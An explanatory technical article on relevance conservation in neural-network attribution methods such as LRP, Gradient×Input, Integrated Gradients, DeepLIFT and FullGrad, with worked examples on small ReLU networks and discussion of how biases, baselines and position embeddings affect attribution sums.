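# Relevance conservation in attribution methods for gated and skip-connected neural networks

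## What relevance propagation computes and what conservation means

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, usually adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. For many years the standard function was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A person can follow this arithmetic for a single unit but not for millions of weights, and the output alone does not show which parts of the input produced it.

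An attribution method explains one output at a time, such as a network's score for the class "cat". It gives every input a score, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to that output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from the output. The quantity LRP passes back is called relevance. It starts as the output score, and each layer divides it among the units below until it reaches the inputs. Conservation is the requirement that the total relevance stay the same from layer to layer. If every layer meets it, the attributions sum to the output score.

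### Contributions in a linear model

In a model with no hidden layers, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the natural contribution of input $i$ is the term $w_i x_i$, and these terms and the bias $b$ sum to the output. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, contrast this with the gradient, which in a linear model is just the weight $w_i$. The gradient is the same for every $x$, so it doesn't show whether a feature is present in a particular image. The gradients also don't generally sum to the output.

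Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A model predicts future capital from two investments as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. But if someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the resulting 115,000 dollars. Gradient×Input, the gradient multiplied by the input, attributes 105,000 dollars to the first investment and 10,000 to the second.

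Conservation alone does not determine the terms $w_i x_i$. For example, $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ equals 1 at the point (1, 1), and its terms are 3 and −2. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of the terms gives 0.6 and 0.4 instead. Both pairs sum to 1, but the second gives $x_2$ positive relevance even though it lowers the output. Bach and colleagues used a counterexample of this form to show that a conserving attribution is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful. They therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that many propagation rules can satisfy.

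### The propagation rules

Some notation is needed. Let $a_j$ be the activation (the output value) of unit $j$ in one layer, $w_{jk}$ the weight from it to unit $k$ in the layer above, and $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$ the sum that unit $k$ computes before its nonlinearity. Let $R_k$ be the relevance that has already arrived at unit $k$, and let the message $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ be the part of it that goes down to unit $j$. The constraints of Bach and colleagues are then two:

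$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

The equation on the left is local conservation: unit $k$ sends down exactly what it holds. The equation on the right defines the relevance of a lower unit as the sum of the messages it receives. By the equation on the right, the total relevance of the lower layer is the sum of all the messages between the two layers. By the equation on the left, the total relevance of the upper layer is the same sum. So the two layers have the same total relevance. Repeating the step from the output down to the inputs gives global conservation, $\sum_i R_i = f(x)$. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current into a junction equals the current out of it.

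What remains is to choose the messages. The simplest rule, LRP-0, shares the relevance of a unit in proportion to what each lower unit contributed to its sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} R_k .$$

Without a bias, the fractions for each $k$ add up to one, and local conservation holds exactly. A bias inside $z_k$ takes a share of the relevance that no input receives. The rule's weakness is that its denominator can be close to zero. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 has two incoming contributions, 5 and −4.99, so that $z_k = 0.01$. LRP-0 assigns 500 and −499 to the inputs, which still add up to 1 but are unreasonably large for a unit with relevance 1.

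LRP-ε adds a small stabilizer, with the same sign as $z_k$, to the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)} R_k .$$

With ε = 0.1, the two messages shrink to about 45.5 and −45.4. They now sum to 0.09, so the stabilizer has absorbed 91% of the relevance. The loss is large because the contributions nearly cancel. For a unit with $z_k = 10$, the same ε would absorb about 1%.

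LRP-γ takes a different route and favours positive weights. Writing $w^+$ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)} R_k ,$$

where a bias, if there is one, joins the denominator in the same way. With γ = 1 and non-negative activations, the contributions 5 and −4.99 count as 10 and −4.99, and the messages come to about 2 and −1. That is both bounded and conserving. As γ grows without limit, LRP-γ turns into the z+ rule, which drops negative weights altogether:

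$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+} R_k .$$

The z+ rule is also a special case of a two-parameter rule in the original paper, where Bach and colleagues normalize the positive and negative contributions separately and weight them by factors α and β that sum to one. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 keeps only the positive contributions.

Because conservation is local, practitioners can use different rules in different layers without changing the total relevance. They commonly use LRP-0 near the output, LRP-ε in the middle layers, and LRP-γ near the input.

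### A small network by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y = 2h_1 - h_2 .$$

At $x = (2, 1)$ the hidden units are $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the output is $y = 5$.

LRP-0 starts with relevance 5 at the output. The contributions to $y$ are 6 from $h_1$ and −1 from $h_2$, so the hidden units receive 6 and −1. Now each hidden unit divides what it holds:

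- $h_1$ has contributions 2 and 1 out of a sum of 3. It sends 4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$.
- $h_2$ has contributions 2 and −1 out of a sum of 1. It holds −1, so it sends −2 to $x_1$ and +1 to $x_2$.

The input scores are therefore 4 − 2 = 2 for $x_1$ and 2 + 1 = 3 for $x_2$, which sum to 5. The input $x_2$ gets positive relevance through $h_2$ because it reduces the activation of a unit that reduces the output.

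The other rules give different results for the same network and input. Below, ε is set to 1, far larger than anyone would use in practice, to make the leak visible.

| Rule | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum of input scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 5 | −0.83 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 5.45 | −0.45 | 3.03 | 1.97 | 5 |
| z+ | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |

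LRP-ε leaves a conservation residual (the output minus the sum of the input scores) of 1.67. LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z+ rule conserve relevance exactly, but LRP-0 ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$, while the other two rank $x_1$ above $x_2$. A user who checked only the sums would have no reason to prefer either ranking.

### When LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input

With both hidden units active, the example network reduces to $y = 2(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2$. The gradient is (1, 3), and multiplying it by the input gives (2, 3), the same as LRP-0. The two methods would also agree with other weights and inputs.

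To see why, write the relevance of every unit as its activation times a factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$, with the factor equal to 1 at the output. Substituting this into LRP-0 gives a recursion for the factors, and the chain rule gives a recursion for the derivatives of the output:

$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{f(z_k)}{z_k}\, c_k , \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = \sum_k w_{jk}\, f'(z_k)\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k} ,$$

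where $f$ is the nonlinearity and $a_k = f(z_k)$. The only difference is that LRP has the ratio $f(z)/z$ where the chain rule has the slope $f'(z)$. For a ReLU the two are equal, since both are 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The factors are then the gradients, and $R_i = x_i\, \partial y / \partial x_i$ at the inputs.

Ancona and colleagues state that this equality requires ReLU nonlinearities throughout, no units that multiply two signals together, and a stabilizer small enough to ignore. They credit earlier proofs to Shrikumar and colleagues and to Kindermans and colleagues, both from 2016. Fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers are all allowed. Biases break conservation, but they don't break the equality as long as the LRP denominator includes them. Other nonlinearities break the equality. For the hyperbolic tangent at $z = 2$, the ratio of output to input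 is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07, so LRP-0 passes back almost seven times as much through that unit as the gradient does.

Ancona and colleagues use this result to implement LRP-ε by replacing the derivative of each nonlinearity with the ratio $f(z)/z$ and then calling an ordinary automatic differentiation library. It also means that LRP-0 inherits the gradient's problems. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient can change so much faster than the output from one input to the next that it resembles white noise. Samek and colleagues show this on consecutive video frames of a weightlifter, and regard LRP-γ as a way of smoothing the gradient within a single backward pass.

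### Homogeneity and Euler's theorem

Why do the scores in the example sum to the output at all? For Gradient×Input the answer is a classical theorem about scaling. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying its whole input by a positive factor α multiplies its output by $\alpha^k$:

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x) \quad \text{for all } \alpha > 0 .$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to α and set α = 1. The left side becomes $\sum_i x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$ and the right side becomes $k f(x)$. This is Euler's theorem:

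$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\, f(x) .$$

If a function is homogeneous of degree $k$, Gradient×Input sums to $k$ times the output wherever the derivative exists, which for a ReLU means everywhere except at the kink. Relevance is therefore conserved when $k = 1$. Conversely, if Gradient×Input sums to the output at every input, the function is homogeneous of degree 1.

The theorem also applies to one layer at a time. Suppose a layer computes $a' = g(a)$ and every component of $g$ is homogeneous of degree $k$. Then the chain rule gives

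$$\sum_j a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = \sum_m \frac{\partial y}{\partial a'_m} \sum_j a_j \frac{\partial a'_m}{\partial a_j} = k \sum_m a'_m \frac{\partial y}{\partial a'_m} .$$

The total below the layer is $k$ times the total above it. We can therefore test a single component for conservation by doubling its input and checking whether its output doubles, without understanding the rest of the network.

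Weighted sums without a bias and ReLUs are positively homogeneous of degree 1. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) also include max-pooling and min-pooling, which pick the largest or smallest of a group of values. A stack of such layers also has degree 1, because degrees multiply when functions are composed. A weighted sum with a bias does not have this property, since doubling the input does not double the bias. A product of two signals has degree 2, so its Gradient×Input scores sum to twice the output. A ratio of two signals has degree 0, so its scores sum to zero.

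A numerical example of the last case also shows the most common repair. The function $f = x_1 / (x_1 + x_2)$ has output 0.75 at the point (3, 1). Its gradient there is (1/16, −3/16), and multiplying by the input gives scores of 3/16 and −3/16, which sum to 0 instead of 0.75. The repair is to treat the denominator as a constant by blocking the gradient through $x_1 + x_2$ in the backward pass while keeping its value at 4. Software libraries call this operation "detach" or "stop-gradient". The function then behaves as $x_1/4$, which is linear, and the scores are 0.75 and 0, which sum to the output.

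However, the repaired attribution gives $x_2$ no score, even though the output depends on $x_2$ and would rise to 1 if $x_2$ were zero. Treating a quantity as constant restores conservation by ignoring one of the ways the inputs affect the output. Degree 1 alone is not enough to show that this is reasonable, which has to be judged separately for each component.

### Methods that measure from a baseline

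Two other widely used methods promise a sum of a slightly different kind. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $\bar{x}$ that the user chooses, often all zeros. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)\, dt .$$

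The scores sum to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. Completeness does not require homogeneity or the absence of biases, because any constant in the output cancels in the difference.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, reaches a similar sum with a single backward pass. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline, records every activation, and then proceeds like LRP, but with differences in place of values:

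$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk} - \bar{a}_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k} - \bar{a}_{j'} w_{j'k})} R_k ,$$

starting from $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$ at the output. Ancona and colleagues describe it as a fast approximation to Integrated Gradients, in which each nonlinearity contributes its average slope between the baseline and the input. They also point out that DeepLIFT in this form loses completeness when a network multiplies signals together, whereas Integrated Gradients keeps it.

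On the small network with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both return (2, 3), as LRP-0 does. Integrated Gradients agrees with LRP-0 because a bias-free ReLU network has a constant gradient along any straight line out from the origin. DeepLIFT agrees because the baseline activations are all zero, which reduces its rule to LRP-0. If the baseline is instead (0, 1), where the output is 2, the difference to explain is 3, and only $x_1$ differs between the baseline and the input, so both methods return (3, 0). The score of $x_2$ falls from 3 to 0 even though the network and the input are the same.

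Conservation in the sense of LRP and completeness therefore coincide only when the baseline output is zero. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) class Gradient×Input and LRP as methods with an implicit baseline, fixed by the method, and Integrated Gradients as a method with an explicit one. They tested a small ReLU network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three known equations, and used those equations to derive a separate reference attribution for each kind of method. They conclude that the two kinds measure different things and that there is no single true explanation that all the methods approximate.

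LRP was also faster than Integrated Gradients in a comparison by Samek and colleagues on the image classifier VGG-16. LRP produced about 204 explanations per second, while Integrated Gradients, with 25 gradient evaluations per explanation, produced about 6.

### Tests of faithfulness

Relevance scores can add up to the correct total without matching the network's behaviour. Researchers usually test this match, called faithfulness, by changing the input and observing how the output changes.

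The deletion test, also known as pixel-flipping, removes the inputs one after another, starting with the most relevant, and records the output after each step. A faster fall in the output counts as a better attribution. Each removed input has to be replaced with something, and the choice matters. Ancona and colleagues set pixels to zero, while Samek and colleagues fill them in from their surroundings to avoid visible artefacts. Even with that precaution, a fast fall can mislead. In Samek and colleagues' experiments, Integrated Gradients had by far the steepest initial drop, but an image of a dog still looked almost intact after losing 10% of its pixels and most of its class score. The procedure had in effect built an adversarial example, an input that fools the network without any visible reason.

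Insertion works in the opposite direction. It starts with an empty input and adds the most relevant parts first. A faster rise in the model's output indicates a better attribution.

A third measure combines two deletion curves. Let $A_{\text{most}}$ be the area under the curve when the most relevant inputs go first, and $A_{\text{least}}$ the area when the least relevant go first. Then

$$\Delta A^F = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}} .$$

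If an attribution is good, the output stays high for a long time when the least relevant features are deleted first and drops quickly when the most relevant are deleted first, so larger values are better. A random ranking scores about zero on average, which gives the measure a reference point that a single deletion curve lacks.

Leave-one-out removes each input separately and records the change in the output. It serves as both a test and an attribution method. In the small network, setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2, so the leave-one-out scores are (3, 3). These sum to 6 rather than 5, so they do not conserve relevance, and they match neither LRP-0 nor the z+ rule. Deletion also fails to distinguish those two rules here, since the output goes from 5 to 2 to 0 whichever input is removed first.

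Ancona and colleagues explain why such disagreements are unavoidable. An attribution satisfies their condition, Sensitivity-n, if the scores of every set of $n$ inputs sum to the change in the output when that set is removed. Leave-one-out satisfies this for $n = 1$ by construction. Completeness with a zero baseline is the same condition with $n$ equal to the total number of inputs. None of the methods they studied can satisfy it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot represent how inputs act together. They saw the consequence on a handwritten-digit classifier, where deleting the pixels that leave-one-out ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but from about 20 pixels onward, deleting those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had the larger effect.

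## Bias terms and other constants that have no input behind them

The small network in the previous section had no biases, which is why its LRP-0 scores summed to the output. Almost every network in use has biases, so LRP also has to allocate the part of the output that comes from these constants, which are fixed during training and don't depend on the input.

### The bias as a neuron fixed at 1

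The usual device is to treat the bias as one more neuron in the layer below. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write it as a neuron with constant activation $a_0 = 1$, whose connection weight is the bias. LRP-0 then gives it a share of relevance like any other neuron:

$$R_{b_k} = \frac{b_k}{z_k} R_k .$$

An ordinary neuron passes its relevance to the layer below, but the bias neuron has no connections to that layer, so its share of the relevance stays there.

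As a result, "conservation" can mean two different things. If the bias neurons count as places where relevance may end up, LRP-0 conserves it exactly:

$$\sum_i R_i + \sum_k R_{b_k} = f(x) ,$$

where $k$ runs over every unit that has a bias. If only the inputs count, their scores miss the output by the total bias share. It is easy to read a claim about one as a claim about the other. Arras and colleagues state in their main text that the input scores sum to the output, and add in a footnote that this is exact only up to the relevance that biases and the stabilizer absorb. Eberle and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by proving conservation only for ReLU networks whose biases are all zero.

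Adding a bias of 1 to the first hidden unit of the small network gives

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y = 2h_1 - h_2 .$$

At $x = (2, 1)$ the hidden units are now 4 and 1, and the output is 7. LRP-0 assigns 8 to $h_1$ and −1 to $h_2$. $x_1$, $x_2$ and the bias contribute 2, 1 and 1 to $h_1$, so they receive 4, 2 and 2 of its relevance. From $h_2$, $x_1$ receives −2 and $x_2$ receives +1, as before. The totals are 2 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_2$ and 2 for the bias.

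With both hidden units active, the network computes $y = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2$. Adding the bias raises the output from 5 to 7 but leaves the input scores unchanged, because LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input here and the gradient (1, 3) does not depend on the constant.

The same accounting applies to the shift parameters of normalization layers and to the constants in selective state-space models such as Mamba.

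### Handing the bias share to the inputs

The input scores sum to 7 only if the bias share of 2 goes to $x_1$ and $x_2$. One way to do this is to drop the bias from the denominator, which divides all of $h_1$'s relevance of 8 in the ratio 2 to 1. Another is to split the bias share equally among the unit's inputs.

| Treatment of the bias | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Bias | Sum of input scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
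| Trap its share | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Drop it from the denominator | 3.33 | 3.67 | none | 7 |
| Split its share equally | 3 | 4 | none | 7 |

Both repairs restore the sum, but they also change the relative relevance of the inputs. The ratio of $x_1$'s relevance to $x_2$'s is 0.67 when the bias keeps its share, 0.91 when the denominator omits the bias, and 0.75 when the bias's share is split equally. Nothing in this network supports either change, because the bias adds 1 to $h_1$ whatever the inputs are, and no part of it belongs to $x_1$ rather than $x_2$.

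Dropping the bias from the denominator can also reverse the sign of an input's relevance. Suppose a unit has input contributions of −1 and −0.5 and a bias of 2, so its sum is 0.5, and its relevance is also 0.5. LRP-0 assigns −1 and −0.5 to the inputs and 2 to the bias. Without the bias, the inputs get +0.33 and +0.17, even though both lowered the activation. As a side effect, the equal split gives relevance to lower units whose activation is zero, which LRP-0 never does.

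Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, tested the equal split. In the notation used here, their rule is

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk} + \frac{1}{N}\big(\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k) + \delta\, b_k\big)}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)} R_k ,$$

where $N$ is the number of lower units connected to unit $k$. With δ = 1, the numerators add up to the denominator and the rule conserves relevance over the inputs. With δ = 0, the bias keeps its share. The stabilizer's share goes back to the lower units in either case.

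They compared the two settings on an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence one word at a time, which rated film-review sentences on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 test sentences by setting the words' vectors to zero. If the model had classified a sentence correctly, they deleted the most relevant words first and looked for a fall in accuracy; if not, they deleted the least relevant first and looked for a rise. The conserving setting did slightly worse than the other, and they recommend letting the bias absorb its share. The difference is small and comes from one model, and the test depends only on the ranking of words within a sentence. Still, the result gives no reason to think that restoring the sum improves the scores.

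### Small activations with large bias shares

A bias share can be far larger in magnitude than the relevance of the unit it comes from. If the bias of $h_1$ is −2.9 instead of 1, the contributions 2 and 1 and the bias sum to only 0.1, and $h_1$ holds relevance 0.2. LRP-0 multiplies that relevance by 2/0.1, 1/0.1 and −2.9/0.1, which gives 4 to $x_1$, 2 to $x_2$ and −5.8 to the bias. These shares still add up to 0.2, but the inputs receive a total of 6 from $h_1$, 30 times its relevance, even though it contributes almost nothing to the output.

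With the messages from $h_2$ included, the input scores are again 2 and 3, but the output has fallen to −0.8. A user who reads only the input scores sees two positive contributions, even though the output is negative. Dropping the bias from the denominator gives −1.87 and 1.07, and the equal split gives −0.9 and 0.1, so the choice of treatment changes the sign of the first input's score.

Removing each input in turn supports the negative sign for $x_1$. Setting $x_1$ to zero raises the output from −0.8 to 0, and setting only $x_2$ to zero lowers it from −0.8 to −2, so the leave-one-out scores are −0.8 and 1.2. The bias of −2.9 acts as a threshold that the inputs only just reach, so removing either one switches $h_1$ off. LRP-0 correctly describes the slope above the threshold, where a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output, but it does not show how close the threshold is. This example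 does not show that trapping the share is always the more faithful choice.

The z+ rule avoids the amplification. Arras and colleagues give a general form of the LRP rules in which the bias goes through the same transformation as the other weights. If that transformation keeps only positive weights, a negative bias drops out, and the inputs receive 0.13 and 0.07 from $h_1$. A positive bias stays in the denominator and still absorbs relevance, but its share of the unit's relevance lies between 0 and 1.

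Bias shares can also cancel each other. If $h_1$ has a bias of 1 and $h_2$ has a bias of 2, the hidden units are 4 and 3, the output is 5, and the input scores are 2 and 3. The conservation residual is zero even though the bias shares are +2 and −2. Comparing the sum of the input scores with the output is therefore not enough to measure a model's total bias share.

The ε stabilizer absorbs relevance in much the same way. It behaves like an extra constant in the denominator that has no input behind it. Writing $s_k$ for the sign of $z_k$, the messages that LRP-ε sends down from unit $k$ sum to

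$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k - \frac{b_k}{z_k + \varepsilon s_k} R_k - \frac{\varepsilon s_k}{z_k + \varepsilon s_k} R_k .$$

The second term is the bias's share and the third is the stabilizer's. As a fraction of $R_k$, the stabilizer's share is ε/(|$z_k$| + ε), which lies between 0 and 1, whereas the bias's share can have either sign and any size. In the example with bias −2.9, setting ε to 0.1 doubles the denominator, so the inputs get 2 and 1 instead of 4 and 2, the bias gets −2.9, and the stabilizer gets 0.1.

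This loss is partly deliberate. Arras and colleagues note that a large ε keeps only the most salient parts of an explanation. But a small ε does little to limit amplification. At 0.001, the value Arras and colleagues used in the 2017 experiment, the stabilizer would absorb about 1% of this unit's relevance, and the inputs would still get nearly 4 and 2.

### Reporting the biases as part of the explanation

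Another option is to leave the bias shares where they are and show them to the user. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that the output of a ReLU network splits exactly into an input part and a bias part:

$$f(x; b) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k} .$$

Multiplying all the inputs and biases by α multiplies the output by α, so the network is homogeneous of degree 1 in inputs and biases together, and the equation follows from Euler's theorem. In the first example, the input terms are 2 and 3 and the bias term is 2, for a total of 7. In a ReLU network, each bias term is exactly the share that LRP-0 traps, so the method computes nothing new, but it reports the trapped relevance as a result instead of treating it as a leak.

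Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that one score per input is not enough. Within a region where a ReLU network is linear, it computes $w^\top x + b$, which has $D + 1$ parameters for $D$ inputs. They require an attribution to stay the same throughout such a region, which they call weak dependence, and to determine the output once the input is known, which is a broader definition of completeness than the one in the previous section. A list of $D$ scores cannot in general meet both requirements, because different combinations of weights and bias must share the same list. It can meet both if all the biases are zero.

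A large bias share does not mean that the input is unimportant. For example, the inner unit of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is off at $x = 2$. The gradient is therefore zero, so the input gets no score and the outer constant accounts for the entire output of 1. But if $x$ were 0, the output would be 0. The bias share shows which parameters supplied the value at this point, not what would happen if the input changed.

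For images, the bias terms can become a picture. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so its bias enters the computation once per position, and each of these terms has a place in the image. The FullGrad map combines them with Gradient×Input:

$$S(x) = \psi\big(\nabla_x f \odot x\big) + \sum_{l} \sum_{c} \psi\big(f^b_{l,c}\big) .$$

Here $f^b_{l,c}$ holds the bias terms of channel $c$ in layer $l$, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ψ takes absolute values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Although the decomposition is complete, the displayed map no longer preserves the exact sum after these steps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, adds that FullGrad in practice also discards the bias terms of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

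Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad's map, not its decomposition. On ImageNet photographs and a VGG-16 classifier, they blacked out the least relevant pixels first and measured how much the output changed. They chose this order because removing the most relevant pixels produced artefacts that made several methods look no better than random. FullGrad caused the smallest change, ahead of the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Grad-CAM (a coarser map from an intermediate layer). In a second test, they removed the most relevant pixels from every image in CIFAR-100, a dataset of smaller images, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell most when they used FullGrad to select the pixels.

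These results support using information from the biases to rank image regions, but they don't show that conservation was responsible, since ψ had already removed it. The best choice of ψ also depended on the task. Taking absolute values worked badly when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, because that task depends on the sign of each score. Keeping the signs helped on that task but hurt on the two main tests.

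### Baselines in place of constants

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT attribute the difference between the network's output and its baseline output, so a constant that appears in both cancels. With the bias of 1 on $h_1$ and a baseline of (0, 0), the baseline output is 2, and both methods return scores of 2 and 3, which sum to the difference of 5. The constant is included in the baseline output, which the scores do not explain.

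But a bias inside a ReLU does not always cancel. With the bias of −2.9, the baseline output is 0 and the difference to explain is −0.8. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). Because $h_1$ is off for the first 97% of the way, the gradient through it contributes only over the last 3%, and the scores are −1.87 and 1.07. DeepLIFT gives the same scores, as does LRP when the bias is dropped from its denominator. In general, for an active unit in the first hidden layer and a zero baseline, DeepLIFT matches the trapping rule when the bias is positive and the dropping rule when it is negative.

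That partly justifies the dropping rule for negative biases, but only relative to a baseline of zero, and the user has to defend that choice. Srinivas and Fleuret show how the path from the baseline affects the scores. Their example function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients returns (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The input with the higher score changes from $x_2$ to $x_1$, although the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ at all three points. The scores correctly describe the path from zero, but they mislead anyone who wants to know how the function behaves near the input.

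### Networks trained without biases

The most direct solution is to have no biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, set the bias of every layer to zero and train the network that way. If the activations and pooling are homogeneous too, Gradient×Input sums to the output and equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, as in the small network. They extend the link between the two methods to functions of any degree $k \geq 1$. The gradient at $\alpha x$ is then $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$, and therefore

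$$x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\, x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) .$$

One backward pass then replaces the 20 to 300 gradient evaluations that Integrated Gradients usually needs.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases. One of them, a ResNet-50, had no normalization layers. The table gives top-5 accuracy (how often the correct category is among the model's five highest-scoring categories) and the average relative difference between Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients.

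| Model | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowers accuracy by 0.19 to 1.44 percentage points. The most accurate model loses the most, which may matter for extending the result to stronger models. For a small network that used medical survey data to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later, removing the biases made almost no difference. The difference columns also show how much the constants matter in ordinary networks, where the two attribution methods disagree almost completely. The remaining disagreement in the bias-free networks comes from approximating the integral numerically.

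The bias-free AlexNet was also insensitive to contrast. Multiplying an image by 0.3 multiplies all its class scores by 0.3, so the ranking of classes stays the same, whereas the ordinary AlexNet lost accuracy as contrast fell. This is an advantage for photographs but can be a defect for other data, because such a network cannot apply a fixed threshold to the overall size of its input and always outputs zero when the input is zero. Hesse and colleagues name the zero output as a limitation, along with the built-in zero baseline, which tends to give low scores to features whose values are near zero. They advise practitioners to check first whether their model can do without biases. The method also cannot explain an existing model with biases, because deleting them from a trained network produces a different network.

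### Position embeddings

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain a constant that is harder to classify. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word, or a patch of an image) into a vector called an embedding. Its attention layers, which combine information across tokens, have no built-in sense of order. Many models therefore add a second learned vector that depends only on the position, so that the first layer receives

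$$z_i = E_i + P_i ,$$

where $E_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $P_i$ is the vector for that position. The third position gets the same $P_3$ in every sentence, just as a unit gets the same bias. But which token $P_3$ is added to depends on the order of the input, so the position vectors carry information that the token embeddings alone do not.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that explanations should treat the input as pairs of tokens and positions. For learned position vectors they apply LRP-ε to the addition, entry by entry:

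$$R(P_i) = P_i\, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon} .$$

They prove that discarding the position vector's share of the relevance violates conservation. In the image classifier DeiT, this share was 16.75% of the total relevance in the Tiny version, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base, which is too much to ignore. The violation occurs only if a method splits the relevance of $z_i$ and then discards the position part. A method that stops at $z_i$ loses no relevance and gives each token the total of both parts. Unlike the bias of a hidden unit, each position vector is attached to exactly one token, so it is natural to assign its share to that token.

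Many language models, including the Llama family, encode position with rotary embeddings. These rotate the query and key vectors in each attention layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. In every layer, Bakish and colleagues assign half of each rotated vector's relevance to its rotation, and they add these amounts to the token's score.

They also construct a toy model in which ordinary LRP gives every token a score of zero. The model's weights on token content are all zero, so its output comes entirely from a position-dependent term and a bias. Zero is the correct score for the tokens' content, because changing the tokens would not change the output. They call the zero scores unfaithful, but the example shows only that ordinary LRP cannot assign relevance to position.

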